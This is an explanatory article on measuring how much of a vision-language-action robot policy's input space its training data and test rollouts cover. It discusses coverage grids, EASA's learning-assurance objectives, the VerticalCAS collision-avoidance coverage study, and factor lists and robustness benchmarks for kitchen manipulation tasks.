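# Coverage Metrics for the Inputs of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies

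## What a robot policy takes in and what it means to cover it

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a learned controller that maps camera images, a language instruction and the robot's readings of its own body to robot motions. Coverage metrics measure how much of the range of the policy's possible inputs a dataset reaches. The dataset may be the recordings the policy learned from, or the trial runs offered as evidence that the policy is safe to use.

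The idea of coverage comes from software testing, where engineers have long measured which lines and branches of a program their tests execute. In *Input Space Coverage Matters*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) argued that engineers should also measure which inputs the tests contain, because tests that execute every line and branch can still miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. Counting executed lines is even less informative for a neural network, because nearly every input runs through the same code and the count reaches its maximum after very few tests.

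According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the term VLA dates from July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a multimodal language model trained to output robot actions directly. Developers usually start from a pretrained vision-language model and train it further on robot recordings. Policies from 2025 include π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1. Those from 2026 include π0.7, the models described in *TurboVLA* (2026) and *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), and Gemini Robotics 2.5. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents the last of these as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA model.

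### One rollout

LIBERO is a benchmark of 40 manipulation tasks on which many VLA papers report results. In one task, a simulated robot arm with a two-finger gripper is given the instruction "put the bowl on the plate". *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran π0.5 and three other policies on ten LIBERO tasks and allowed each run 20 seconds, or 200 control steps. A rollout is one complete run, from the start state to success, failure or timeout.

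*LeanWAM* (2026) describes a typical LIBERO interface. The policy receives a text instruction and two colour images, one from a fixed camera and one from a camera on the wrist, each 224 pixels square. It also receives eight numbers that give the gripper's position, its orientation and the positions of its two fingers. Readings like these make up the proprioceptive state. The policy outputs an action chunk, which is a short list of future motions. Each motion consists of seven numbers, three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. In the LIBERO set-up of *PhaseLoRA* (2026), a single motion command can shift the gripper by at most 5 centimetres along each axis.

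In the runs by Darwish and colleagues, π0.5 predicts 50 motions, executes the first ten and then takes in new images, so it receives images about 20 times in a full-length rollout. The first ten motions move the arm towards the bowl, so the second pair of images shows the arm in a new place and the bowl from a new angle. If the gripper has clipped the rim, the bowl has moved as well. The policy's own actions, rather than a tester, determine this second input and the ones after it, which engineers call closed-loop operation.

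A policy's success depends heavily on how often it observes the scene. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (Mohsen, Elkaffash et al., 2026) tested SmolVLA, a small VLA policy that also predicts 50 motions at a time, and varied only how many of them the robot executed before observing the scene again. With the same weights and tasks, average success on LIBERO was 75.9% with one motion, 71.0% with 25 and 53.9% with all 50. Executing more motions meant acting for longer on an old image of the scene, which presumably led the robot into different situations.

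The inputs also vary from policy to policy, so a claim about "the input space" has to specify which policy it means. In the comparison in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), OpenVLA and UniVLA receive one external camera view and no proprioceptive state, while OpenVLA-OFT receives both the wrist view and the state. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that accepts up to four cameras with up to six earlier frames each, up to three images of the desired near future, and text fields for speed, quality and control mode.

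### Coverage is a fraction of declared cells

Measuring coverage requires listing the factors that vary between inputs, such as light level or object position, and splitting each factor into values. Each combination of values, one from each factor, is a cell. Coverage is the fraction of these cells that the data reach. For example, *FATE-VLA* (2026), which generates test scenes for VLA policies, measures the fraction of reachable object positions on the desk that its tests visit.

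People choose the denominator of a coverage metric, the number of cells, and their choice can change the result greatly. Suppose a tester is evaluating a robot that picks a cup off a table. She defines two light levels and five zones of the table, which makes ten cells, and runs one rollout in each, so coverage is 100%. A colleague then splits each light level into four and each zone into five, which makes 8 × 25 = 200 cells. The same ten rollouts reach only ten of them, so coverage is 5%.

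The robot and the evidence have not changed. In general, if each rollout has one start setting, n rollouts can reach at most n of N cells. For a fixed number of rollouts, coverage therefore approaches zero as the cells get finer, while a single cell containing every setting gives 100% after one test. Which grid is better depends on the policy. If the policy drops cups only in the darkest quarter of the "dim" range, the coarse grid can count "dim" as covered after a rollout in a brighter part of that range, which would miss the fault. If light makes no difference to the policy, the fine grid requires four times as many rollouts with no benefit.

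Published evaluations show the same effect. Darwish and colleagues built 234 candidate instructions from action templates and the objects in a scene, then chose 90 that together contain every action-object, action-destination and object-destination pair. The *Outcome-Conditioned* study ran every combination of ten tasks, twenty start states, three instruction templates and five visual levels, or 3,000 rollouts per policy. *ThinkWAM* (2026) reports results on LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO tasks, using one start state for each version, but fifty per task on plain LIBERO. The last column below is calculated from these designs using a second, equally defensible choice of cells.

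| Evaluation | Cells as designed | Coverage | Alternative cells | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwish and colleagues | pairs of action, object and destination | 100% | all 234 full instructions | 38% |
| *Outcome-Conditioned* study | its own grid of 3,000 | 100% | the same grid with fifty start states per task | 40% |
| *ThinkWAM* on LIBERO-Plus | 10,030 variants | 100% | each variant from fifty start states | 2% |

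A cell can also be covered even if the policy fails the test, so success rates have to be measured separately. Darwish and colleagues removed three instructions that were already benchmark tasks and ran the remaining 87. An LLM, with human review, had labelled 24 of these as feasible, but none of the four policies completed any of those 24.

### Whose data, and against what standard

Dataset coverage is coverage by the training data, and test coverage is coverage by the rollouts used as evidence. A cell can have either one without the other.

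Whether a dataset covers a task can depend on how narrowly the cell is defined. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, had a robot load a sweet potato into an air fryer and presented this as a task the policy had not been trained on. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the team searched the training data and found only two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus some footage from the open dataset DROID in which a different arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. These data cover the cell if it is defined as "load an air fryer", but not if it is defined as "load a sweet potato into an air fryer with this robot". Ai and colleagues concede that with data this large and varied it is hard to determine which tasks are truly seen or unseen, so even the developer cannot state the dataset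 coverage with confidence.

*ThinkWAM* gives a cleaner example of test coverage. It trained a policy on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, with some random image augmentation, and tested it on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without further training. The training data contained few if any of the shifted cameras and rearranged layouts in those variants, yet the policy succeeded in 84.84% of the runs. A policy can therefore perform well despite thin dataset coverage, but only testing could have shown that this one did.

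Both kinds of data can be judged by two standards, completeness and representativeness, and aviation guidance calls for both. Data are complete if they reach every part of the declared domain, and representative if they follow the operational distribution, which is how often each input occurs in real use.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot works under emergency lighting once in every 2,000 tasks. A test suite with equal numbers of rollouts under daylight, lamps and emergency lighting is complete with respect to light, but it is badly unrepresentative, so its average success rate is a poor guide to an ordinary week. A random sample of 1,000 tasks from the robot's logs is representative by construction, but the chance that it contains no emergency lighting is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%. Adding more rollouts to either set is a slow way to give it the property it lacks. The log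 sample is the better choice for predicting the failure rate in service, and the suite is the better choice for testing whether the robot copes when the power fails.

### Why the inputs resist division

Light levels and table zones are easy to divide into categories because a person chose them for that purpose. The policy instead receives pixels, words and joint readings, and each poses a different problem for measuring coverage.

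Images have no natural axes for a coverage grid. Two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels contain 301,056 numbers. A grid over those numbers would be impossible to build, and it would be useless anyway because the amount of change in the pixels doesn't show whether the robot should act differently. Dimming a lamp changes nearly all the numbers and may leave the right motion untouched, while sliding the bowl two centimetres changes few of them and may make the same grasp miss. Ideally, each cell would hold all the inputs that call for the same action, but the policy may still act differently on inputs in the same cell. *QuoVLA* (2026) argues that because a VLA policy's internal representation keeps different inputs distinct, irrelevant differences in picture or wording can lead to different actions.

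The number of possible instructions is unlimited, since any instruction can take another clause. Darwish and colleagues have a finite list of 234 candidates only because they use a finite set of templates. Real users say things like "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", one of the instructions that Ai and colleagues tried on π0.7. These researchers note that the breadth of their training data makes it hard to quantify how novel a test instruction is.

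The set of objects a robot may meet in a household has no fixed limit. A simulator's scene file names every item, so a tester can count them all, but a household has no such file. People buy new mugs, and a mug with a broken handle or one half hidden behind a kettle may need its own coverage cell. A tester can therefore count the cells that the tests cover but doesn't know the total to divide by.

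Robot states are short lists of numbers, but there are still far too many possible states to test them all. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a 16-number state for an arm on a mobile base. One of the input formats they compare rounds each number to one of 256 levels. This format allows 256^16 states, roughly 3.4 × 10^38, most of which the robot can never physically reach. A tester also has little control over which states occur, because she sets only the starting pose and the policy's actions determine the later states. Two policies that run the same tests therefore cover different states, and a retrained policy may no longer reach states it covered before.

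A coverage claim should include the robot's state, even though feeding the current state to the policy may improve performance only slightly. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the best way of doing so raised average success on 45 tasks from 54.6% to 57.7%. But the arm's pose also determines what the wrist camera sees, so a policy that never receives joint readings still encounters unfamiliar poses through its images.

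### Three families of measure

Nobody can divide the raw inputs directly, so every practical measure divides a stand-in for them. Scene-parameter measures count the combinations of physical settings, such as object position, lighting and camera angle, that appear in the data. Semantic measures count the distinct actions, objects and relations in the instructions or recording labels. Embedding-based measures count the regions that the data occupy in an encoder's vector space. An encoder is a network that turns each image or sentence into a list of numbers called its embedding.

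Scene parameters are easy to obtain in a simulator, where the software sets them, but laborious in a real building, where somebody has to measure them. Semantic counts require labels. Embeddings require neither measurement nor labels, but their regions have no names, so an engineer who finds a gap can't tell from it what to record.

The three kinds of measure can also give different results for the same tests. Besides their 87 new instructions, Darwish and colleagues reworded each of the ten LIBERO tasks in 13 ways and left the objects where they were. All four policies complete the ten tasks in the benchmark's own wording. Over the 130 rewordings, success ranged from 48% to 92% depending on the policy. Neither a scene-parameter measure nor a semantic measure that counts actions and objects would register anything new in those 130 tests, because the scene, actions and objects stayed the same.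 An embedding-based measure would give most of the sentences their own points and so could register the variety, but it would take an experiment to determine whether the distance between points is related to what makes a policy fail.

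## What aviation guidance and robot safety rules ask for

The most detailed official demand for input coverage comes from aviation, where regulators already required code coverage. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers of the most critical programs have to show that their tests exercise every statement and every decision in the code, partly to find code that no requirement explains. This check doesn't work for a neural network, because engineers can't trace any of its weights, the numbers it learns from data, back to a requirement.

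EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, therefore proposed "learning assurance". Developers still write requirements for the whole system, but for the learned part EASA wants evidence that the data are correct, complete and representative, and that the developer has verified the training. The details are in Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024).

The data have to cover the operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions under which the learned component must work. EASA asks the company seeking approval to define the ODD as a list of parameters with ranges. Some parameters describe the surroundings, such as altitude or time of day, and others describe the sensor, such as image brightness or blur from vibration. Developers of self-driving cars instead build ODDs from scenarios (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023, *Data-centric Operational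 Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*).

A mathematical guarantee about unseen inputs would make coverage less important, and EASA asks for one of those too. One formula in the Concept Paper limits the gap between a model's error rate in development and in service to

√[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures how complex a pattern the type of model can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit does not hold. With ten million examples, a d of one million and a δ of 5%, the limit is about 55 percentage points, which is useless as safety evidence. EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose for large networks. The formula also holds only if the training data come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, so someone still has to check the data.

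### EASA's objectives

The Concept Paper lists objectives and, for most of them, "anticipated means of compliance", which EASA expects to accept. Under objective DM-07, the applicant verifies the data. EASA's main example for completeness is to divide the input space into hypercubes, or cells, whose sides are ranges of the ODD parameters, and to count the data points in each cell. EASA says only that the number of subdivisions should follow the granularity that each parameter requires.

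EASA also suggests principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which the data vary most. The applicant plots the data along two or three of these directions and looks for dense clusters and empty patches, either of which may indicate a gap. But the plot leaves out all the other directions, and an empty patch may correspond to inputs that never occur. EASA expects applicants to combine several methods case by case, usually with extensive expert judgement.

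To check that data is representative, EASA suggests standard statistical tests on parameters such as altitude, but warns that these may be too shallow for images because "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". This is a bigger problem for a kitchen robot than for many aviation systems, because a kitchen background contains many objects the robot may have to grasp or avoid.

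A separate objective, DM-08, requires the applicant to confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but EASA doesn't give a figure for that level. It is easy to miss this objective because EASA's chapter on data management ends with DM-07, and DM-08 appears 14 pages later, among the final checks on the whole process. Objectives LM-16 and IMP-12 are slightly more specific. Their means of compliance include evaluating performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", but the applicant still decides how finely to divide each parameter.

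### Attempts to make the objectives measurable

EASA commissioned research on how to meet these objectives. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes two years of work by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They tested methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage to aircraft in images, and keeping drones clear of other aircraft. The methods produced usable results for tables of numbers and images, but not for embeddings of speech. No method measured completeness directly, and the consortium concluded that all of them "remain fuzzy" and need rigorous expert analysis. The consortium recommends using the ODD to decide what data to collect, then correcting the dataset based on the trained model's behaviour.

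The ForMuLA report, which EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published in 2023, proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the demonstration was limited to comparing mission patterns with operating environments, and that the analysts judged the resulting distribution by eye. The ForMuLA report also doesn't specify how small the subspaces should be.

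The same research group has proposed thresholds for representativeness. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found the chi-squared test, one of the tests that EASA suggests, unsuitable for large datasets. With enough data, such a test can reject a dataset over deviations too small to matter. They instead use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of P · ln(P/Q) over all values of a parameter, where P is a value's expected share in service and Q is its share in the data. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match. They suggest treating a result below 0.05 as strong evidence of representativeness and 0.5 or more as a failure, but stress that these are not regulatory limits.

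Suppose a robot works in daylight 80% of the time and under lamps 20% of the time, but a tester splits her rollouts equally between the two. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Although the tester has covered both values, the divergence falls into a middle band where the researchers recommend mitigation or targeted sampling.

The objectives are not yet binding rules. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. A status paper by EASA (2026) for a September 2026 conference doesn't list this second proposal.

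The aviation industry is also writing its own standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Slides on the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), published that month, still listed ED-324 as under development.

### VerticalCAS, a domain small enough to count

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Stefani and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), measured ODD coverage for an AI-based version. It suits the hypercube method unusually well because five variables describe each situation:

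- the other aircraft's relative altitude, in 100 bins of 30 feet
- the aircraft's own vertical speed, in 32 bins
- the other aircraft's vertical speed, in 32 bins
- the time until the two aircraft are closest, in 60 bins of one second
- the previous advisory, which has nine possible values.

Multiplying these numbers gives 55,296,000 cells. The researchers then gave the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advisory one bin each, which reduced the total to 192,000.

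Next they removed cells on physical grounds. They treat a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a near collision, and the system's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. If the two aircraft will be closest in ten seconds, the other aircraft can become a danger only if it is within about 630 feet vertically, so they dropped the cells beyond that distance. They also dropped every cell in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells.

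The team compared these grids with 1.97 million recorded states from its earlier simulations. The first row below is calculated from the study's figures. It is a range because the published totals don't show which previous advisories occurred in each cell.

| Grid | Cells | Cells covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | 6,455 to 58,095 | 0.01% to 0.11% |
| Two variables in single bins | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
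| After the physical constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

Removing irrelevant cells lowered coverage here, though it might be expected to raise it. The constraints removed 60% of all cells but 69% of the covered ones, because the earlier simulations had reached a larger share of the excluded cells than of the remaining ones. The size of the dataset did not indicate its coverage either, since the data contain about 300 recorded states for every covered cell on the 192,000-cell grid.

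The list of 74,415 cells that the simulations missed is the more useful result. Each entry gives a range of altitudes, vertical speeds and times, so an engineer can turn it into a new scenario, run it and recalculate coverage. Stefani and colleagues repeat this until coverage reaches 100%, which they call necessary but not sufficient for safety. Their target is much stricter than EASA's wording about pairs. If "all pairs" means all pairs of values, the original five variables produce only 19,280 pairs, and each recorded state covers ten of them.

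### Whether the reductions are justified

Using a single bin for the other aircraft's vertical speed is reasonable for this dataset, where that aircraft always flies level, but it isn't justified for the declared ODD, where the aircraft may climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. It means that a test against a level-flying aircraft also counts as a test against a climbing one. The researchers could fix this by restricting the ODD to level-flying aircraft, or by restoring the 32 bins and reporting the lower coverage.

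The case for merging the previous advisories is weaker, because the previous advisory is an input to the system and can change the correct output. A pilot who is already climbing on the system's advice may need a different instruction from one who has received no advice, even if the aircraft are in the same positions. A fault that occurs only after a "descend" advisory could therefore go undetected in a cell that counts as covered. The researchers argue that the previous advisory keeps the advice consistent over time and doesn't describe the aircraft's positions. That is a fair reason to merge if the aim is only to list which positions the tests contain.

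Stefani and colleagues also remove all the cells in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. They state that their reductions discard no safety-relevant combination, but that claim conflicts with their own 100-foot threshold. Suppose the system's aircraft is 50 feet below the other one and descending at 100 feet per minute. If the two are closest ten seconds later, the vertical gap will be only about 67 feet. The published total of 76,416 matches the grid exactly if the removal rule applies at every altitude, so the rule excludes this case. If each cell is judged by its midpoint, the rule wrongly excludes about 470 cells, and restoring them would add little testing.

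The rule also assumes that the system will let the aircraft keep separating. A faulty advisory could turn a safe descent into a climb towards the other aircraft. Testers working from the list of missing cells would never be prompted to test for this, because the starting cell is no longer in the grid.

### Robot and machinery rules

Robot rules rely less on the quality of the controller's data. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, concentrates on protective functions such as emergency stops, limits on speed and force, and keeping the robot at a distance from people. It sets reliability requirements for the control systems that carry out these functions. A VLA policy that only chooses the arm's next motion would normally not be one of those systems, so a robot could comply without its developer measuring the policy's input coverage. This approach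 works well for preventing harmful collisions, but a force limit won't stop a robot from putting a plastic bowl on a hot hob. The company that installs the robot has to address such hazards in its risk assessment.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If sensor data control the safety-related operations of an autonomous machine, the manufacturer must also document the data and the testing process where appropriate. The regulation doesn't set a minimum share of inputs that the data must cover.

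ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on the use of AI in safety functions, offers guidance and can't impose a threshold. ISO and IEC planned for its successor, TS 22440, to include requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, is closer to EASA's approach. Developers derive dataset requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, then have to justify what level is sufficient. A robot developer could adopt this procedure but would still have to choose and defend a coverage figure.

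### Which assumptions a VLA policy breaks

Issue 02 covers supervised learning, so its technical scope could include a policy that learns by imitating demonstrations, but not one that its developer improves through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). EASA also won't yet accept systems that continue to learn in service. Issue 02 assumes that a person oversees the system and can override it, which isn't the case for a robot that tidies a flat on its own. The draft Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 2026, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

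EASA expects the applicant to account for the data used in training, but VLA developers often can't inspect the data behind the vision-language model they start from. When an applicant retrains an existing model, EASA applies its data objectives to the new data. It also asks the applicant to identify the original model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. This is hard with a vision-language model because the ability to recognise an irrelevant object isn't in a separate module that an engineer can switch off.

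The DLR method also relies on turning missing cells into tests. A few numbers are enough to start a VerticalCAS simulation in almost any cell. On a real robot, the tester sets only the start of a rollout, so she can't create a state such as "the gripper holds a mug by the rim while the handle presses against a kettle" on demand. In a simulator, she could place the arm in that position directly, but she would have to invent a plausible grasp and contact forces.

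The physical constraints are also hard to transfer. The altitude limit in VerticalCAS follows from how fast an aircraft can climb, but no similar equation determines which objects share a kitchen counter or what people will ask a robot to do with them. Stefani and colleagues would let developers exclude very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. For a household robot, this could exclude unusual situations in which the policy fails.

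Their method is also limited to parameters that are continuous or have a meaningful order. Light level qualifies, but mugs, sponges and verbs have no natural order. The VerticalCAS grid is built from the same five variables that define the system's state, whereas a VLA policy receives pixels. Even a complete grid of factors like light level and object type would therefore not divide the policy's actual input, and two rollouts in the same cell can still differ in any factor the tester left out.

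## Describing scenes and objects as a list of factors

A scene-parameter measure needs a list of factors and their values. VerticalCAS came with one, but a kitchen doesn't, so the tester writes the list herself, in five steps:

1. List the factors. Anything that can change the camera images, the instruction or the correct motion belongs in the first draft.
2. Choose values that span the declared range of each factor, including its extremes.
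3. Set bin widths by how sharply behaviour changes along the factor, with narrow bins where it changes fast.
4. Remove combinations that cannot occur, and write down the reason for each removal.
5. Record every factor left out, along with the value it had during the tests.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies a change as visual if it alters the first camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. A darker worktop is only a visual change, while moving a mug is both visual and behavioural. Making the mug heavier is only behavioural, so a tester who listed factors by looking at pictures would probably miss it.

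Test results can help shorten a long list of factors. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, do this for self-driving cars. They group similar scenario features, take one from each group, and keep the combination that best predicts whether a test passes or fails. They report that their coverage and diversity measures over these features correlate strongly with the number of bugs found. But the method can't pick out a factor that stayed constant in all the tests, because that factor can't help predict which tests fail.

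### A kitchen bench with ten factors

Suppose an arm on a kitchen bench has to put objects in containers when someone asks it to. The tester settles on ten factors:

| Factor | Number of values | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Target object | 12 | mug, glass, bowl, spoon, fork, spatula, sponge, tea towel, apple, tin, spice jar, milk carton |
| Container | 6 | sink, dish rack, drawer, basket, crate, bin |
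| Lighting | 4 | below 100 lux, 100–300, 300–1,000, above 1,000 |
| Camera offset | 3 | less than 1 cm from its calibrated position, 1–3 cm, 3–5 cm |
| Target position | 9 | a 3 × 3 grid of zones, each 30 cm by 20 cm |
| Orientation | 4 | quarter turns |
| Distractor count | 4 | none, 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 |
| Table surface | 5 | oak, steel, white laminate, black stone, patterned cloth |
| Instruction form | 6 | plain command, polite request, unusual verb, object described by its use, irrelevant extra clause, spelling mistake |
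| Start posture | 3 | folded, raised, extended |

The full product has 11,197,440 cells. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took about 19.8 seconds on average to simulate one manipulation task. At that speed, one simulator would take about seven years to run every cell once.

All 72 pairs of object and container are possible here. Removing an impossible pair would cut 155,520 cells. Wang and colleagues wrote their list of invalid pairs by hand and excluded, for example, putting an apple on a ball. Excluding such pairs makes sense when measuring success rates, but someone may still ask a real robot to attempt one, so these pairs need a separate test of whether the robot stops safely. Some cells are duplicates. A plain round bowl looks the same in all four orientations, so 699,840 of its 933,120 cells are redundant. The example keeps them only to simplify the arithmetic.

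The record of omissions for this bench would include its height, the container's position, the objects' weight and whether they are wet, dirt on the lens, and people reaching across. If every test used dry objects on a bench 90 cm high, the record should include those values, because the evidence applies only to them.

### What existing factor lists leave out

The program VLATest generates simulated test scenes for VLA policies from ten settings: the target object's type, position and orientation; the distractors' type, position, orientation and number; the light intensity; and the camera's position and orientation. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors with 21 components. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies 19 perturbations to 28 simulated tasks, with 200 rollouts for each task-perturbation pair. Gao and colleagues name 22 axes, or groups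 of similar factors, and cover 13 of them in a benchmark on a real robot.

| Factor | Wang and colleagues | Fei and colleagues | Morgan and colleagues | Gao and colleagues, first benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different target object | yes | no | no | yes |
| Target object's size | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mass or friction | no | no | no | no |
| Distractors | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Light | intensity | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | colour | no |
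| Camera pose | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Surface or background | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Image blur or fog | no | yes | no | no |
| Arm's start posture | no | yes | not separately | no |
| Instruction wording | in a separate experiment | yes | yes | yes |

No column includes mass or friction. Gao and colleagues compared 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy papers and counted only two that considered hidden object properties of this kind. The entries for light show that two suites can both list "lighting" as a factor without sharing a single test condition. Wang and colleagues list the number of light sources and the camera's resolution and internal parameters among the factors they left out.

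Wang and colleagues also report trajectory coverage, a metric they adapted from work on self-driving cars. Like the measure in *FATE-VLA*, it measures how much of the desk the target objects' positions have covered. It does not measure the path of the arm, despite its name. Ten tests covered 9–10% of the desk, 100 covered 62–66% and 1,000 covered all of it. The researchers took this to indicate that their scenes were sufficient, though they call the metric a pragmatic choice because no established one exists.

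The coverage figures depend almost entirely on the number of tests. If n objects land at random on a desk divided into 100 equal squares, the expected share of squares they hit is 1 − 0.99^n. This gives 9.6% for ten tests, 63.4% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000, so any generator that scatters objects at random would score about the same. All 1,000 scenes for each task also used the default light and camera, so the suite had reached 100% coverage before anyone varied these two factors, which turned out to matter a great deal.

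### Which factors mattered most

Wang and colleagues tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024. On average, these succeeded in 12.8% of scenes that required picking up an object and 0.5% of those that required putting one object into another. The researchers then repeated only the 1,434 successful runs, three times each, with random changes. When light intensity changed by up to twentyfold in either direction, 61.3% still succeeded. When the camera moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 5 degrees about each axis, 34.0% did. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because a policy that succeeds by luck won't always do so again. This should affect both figures, so the camera probably did matter more than the lighting.

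Fei and colleagues found the same for ten newer models and variants, with the arm's starting posture having almost as large an effect as the camera. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Factor changed | Average drop in success (points) | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Arm's start posture | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Image noise | 40 | 10 to 70 |
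| Object layout | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Light | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Instruction wording | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 to 65 |

The order partly reflects how much the researchers varied each factor. For example, they moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance, and no common unit exists for comparing that with a new wall texture. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern, though, in 885 real-robot trials with three policies. Purely visual changes generally did less harm than changes that require a new motion, with camera viewpoint as the exception.

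The ranges in the table are wide because a factor's effect depends on the policy and its sensors. Changes in lighting lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 72 percentage points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 11. Fei and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the wrist camera, which OpenVLA lacks. When they replaced the external camera's images with black frames, three models that still had a wrist view kept success rates between 43% and 67%. A developer who removes the wrist camera to save money would have to reconsider how finely to divide the light levels.

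The ranking also goes out of date. *ΔWAM* (2026) tested a world action model, which is similar to a VLA policy but also learns to predict how the scene will change. The model succeeded in 98.2% of the original LIBERO tasks and 96.2% of those with a changed start posture. The change of posture therefore lowered its success rate by about two points, compared with an average of 60 for the 2025 models. It scored 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus and still had difficulty with large changes of viewpoint and layout.

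LIBERO-Plus is a robustness benchmark, and its 10,030 tasks make a poor denominator for coverage. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidates, removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, and balanced the rest. Of the 2,000 candidates for background, 1,076 remain. The removed settings are still part of any realistic domain, and a new policy may fail in settings that the baseline models handled. Researchers also don't always run the whole set. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a sample of 1,506 tasks, about 15% of the total, with one rollout each.

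### Objects need a list of their own

"Target object" has 12 values in the kitchen example, but each value is one specific store-bought item. The mug can represent all mugs only if the policy responds to all mugs in the same way. Object type also combines several properties that affect a grasp differently, so each property needs its own entry in the list of factors.

- Category determines whether the policy can connect the word to the thing.
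- Size matters relative to the gripper. If the fingers open to 8 cm, the robot can grasp a 7 cm mug around its body but has to take a 9 cm one by the rim or handle.
- Shape determines where the fingers can go and whether the object rolls.
- Material affects both sight and grip. Glass shows the worktop behind it, and wet steel slips.
- Mass is usually invisible, since a full milk carton looks just like an empty one.
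- Deformability means that the object changes during the grasp. A paper cup can buckle under a force that a ceramic one needs.

If the declared domain includes "cups", a tester might divide them into three widths, three kinds of handle, four materials and two heights. This gives 72 types, of which 12 cups can cover at most 17%. The list would still lack folding silicone cups and toddlers' cups with two handles, because "cup" is an open category.

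Random sampling doesn't require a complete list, but 12 cups are also too few for this method. A robot that fails on 22% of all cups still has a 5% chance of succeeding on all 12 randomly chosen ones. Test objects are also rarely chosen at random. They tend to be whatever the laboratory owns or can buy nearby. Small samples are common in robot research. *BridgeVLA++* (2026), for example, uses seven objects to represent categories absent from its robot training data.

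Recording properties also helps to explain failures. Wang and colleagues replaced their 18 standard objects with 56 from YCB, a set of household items that the models had not met in their robot training. Success at picking objects up fell from 12.8% to 3.3%, mostly because the models failed to grasp the right object. They concluded that the models had trouble recognising unfamiliar objects, which is plausible, but the new objects may also have been wider or harder to hold. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar objects of similar size and shape would separate the two explanations.

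A developer can make a defensible claim with 12 test objects by narrowing the domain, either to those 12 objects or to a class such as "rigid, dry, opaque cups, 5 to 8 cm wide and under 400 grams". If she claims a class, she should choose test cups near the limits of each range. The claim still depends on the assumption that cups between the limits behave similarly.

### How bins hide failures

A single bin for "brighter than default" light would hide a large drop in success that VLATest found. About 70% of previously successful runs still succeeded when light intensity was raised to as much as 2.5 times the default, but only about 40% did above eight times the default. Dimming did less harm, with about 60% still succeeding at 0.15 times the default, so bins of equal width on either side of the default would be a poor choice.

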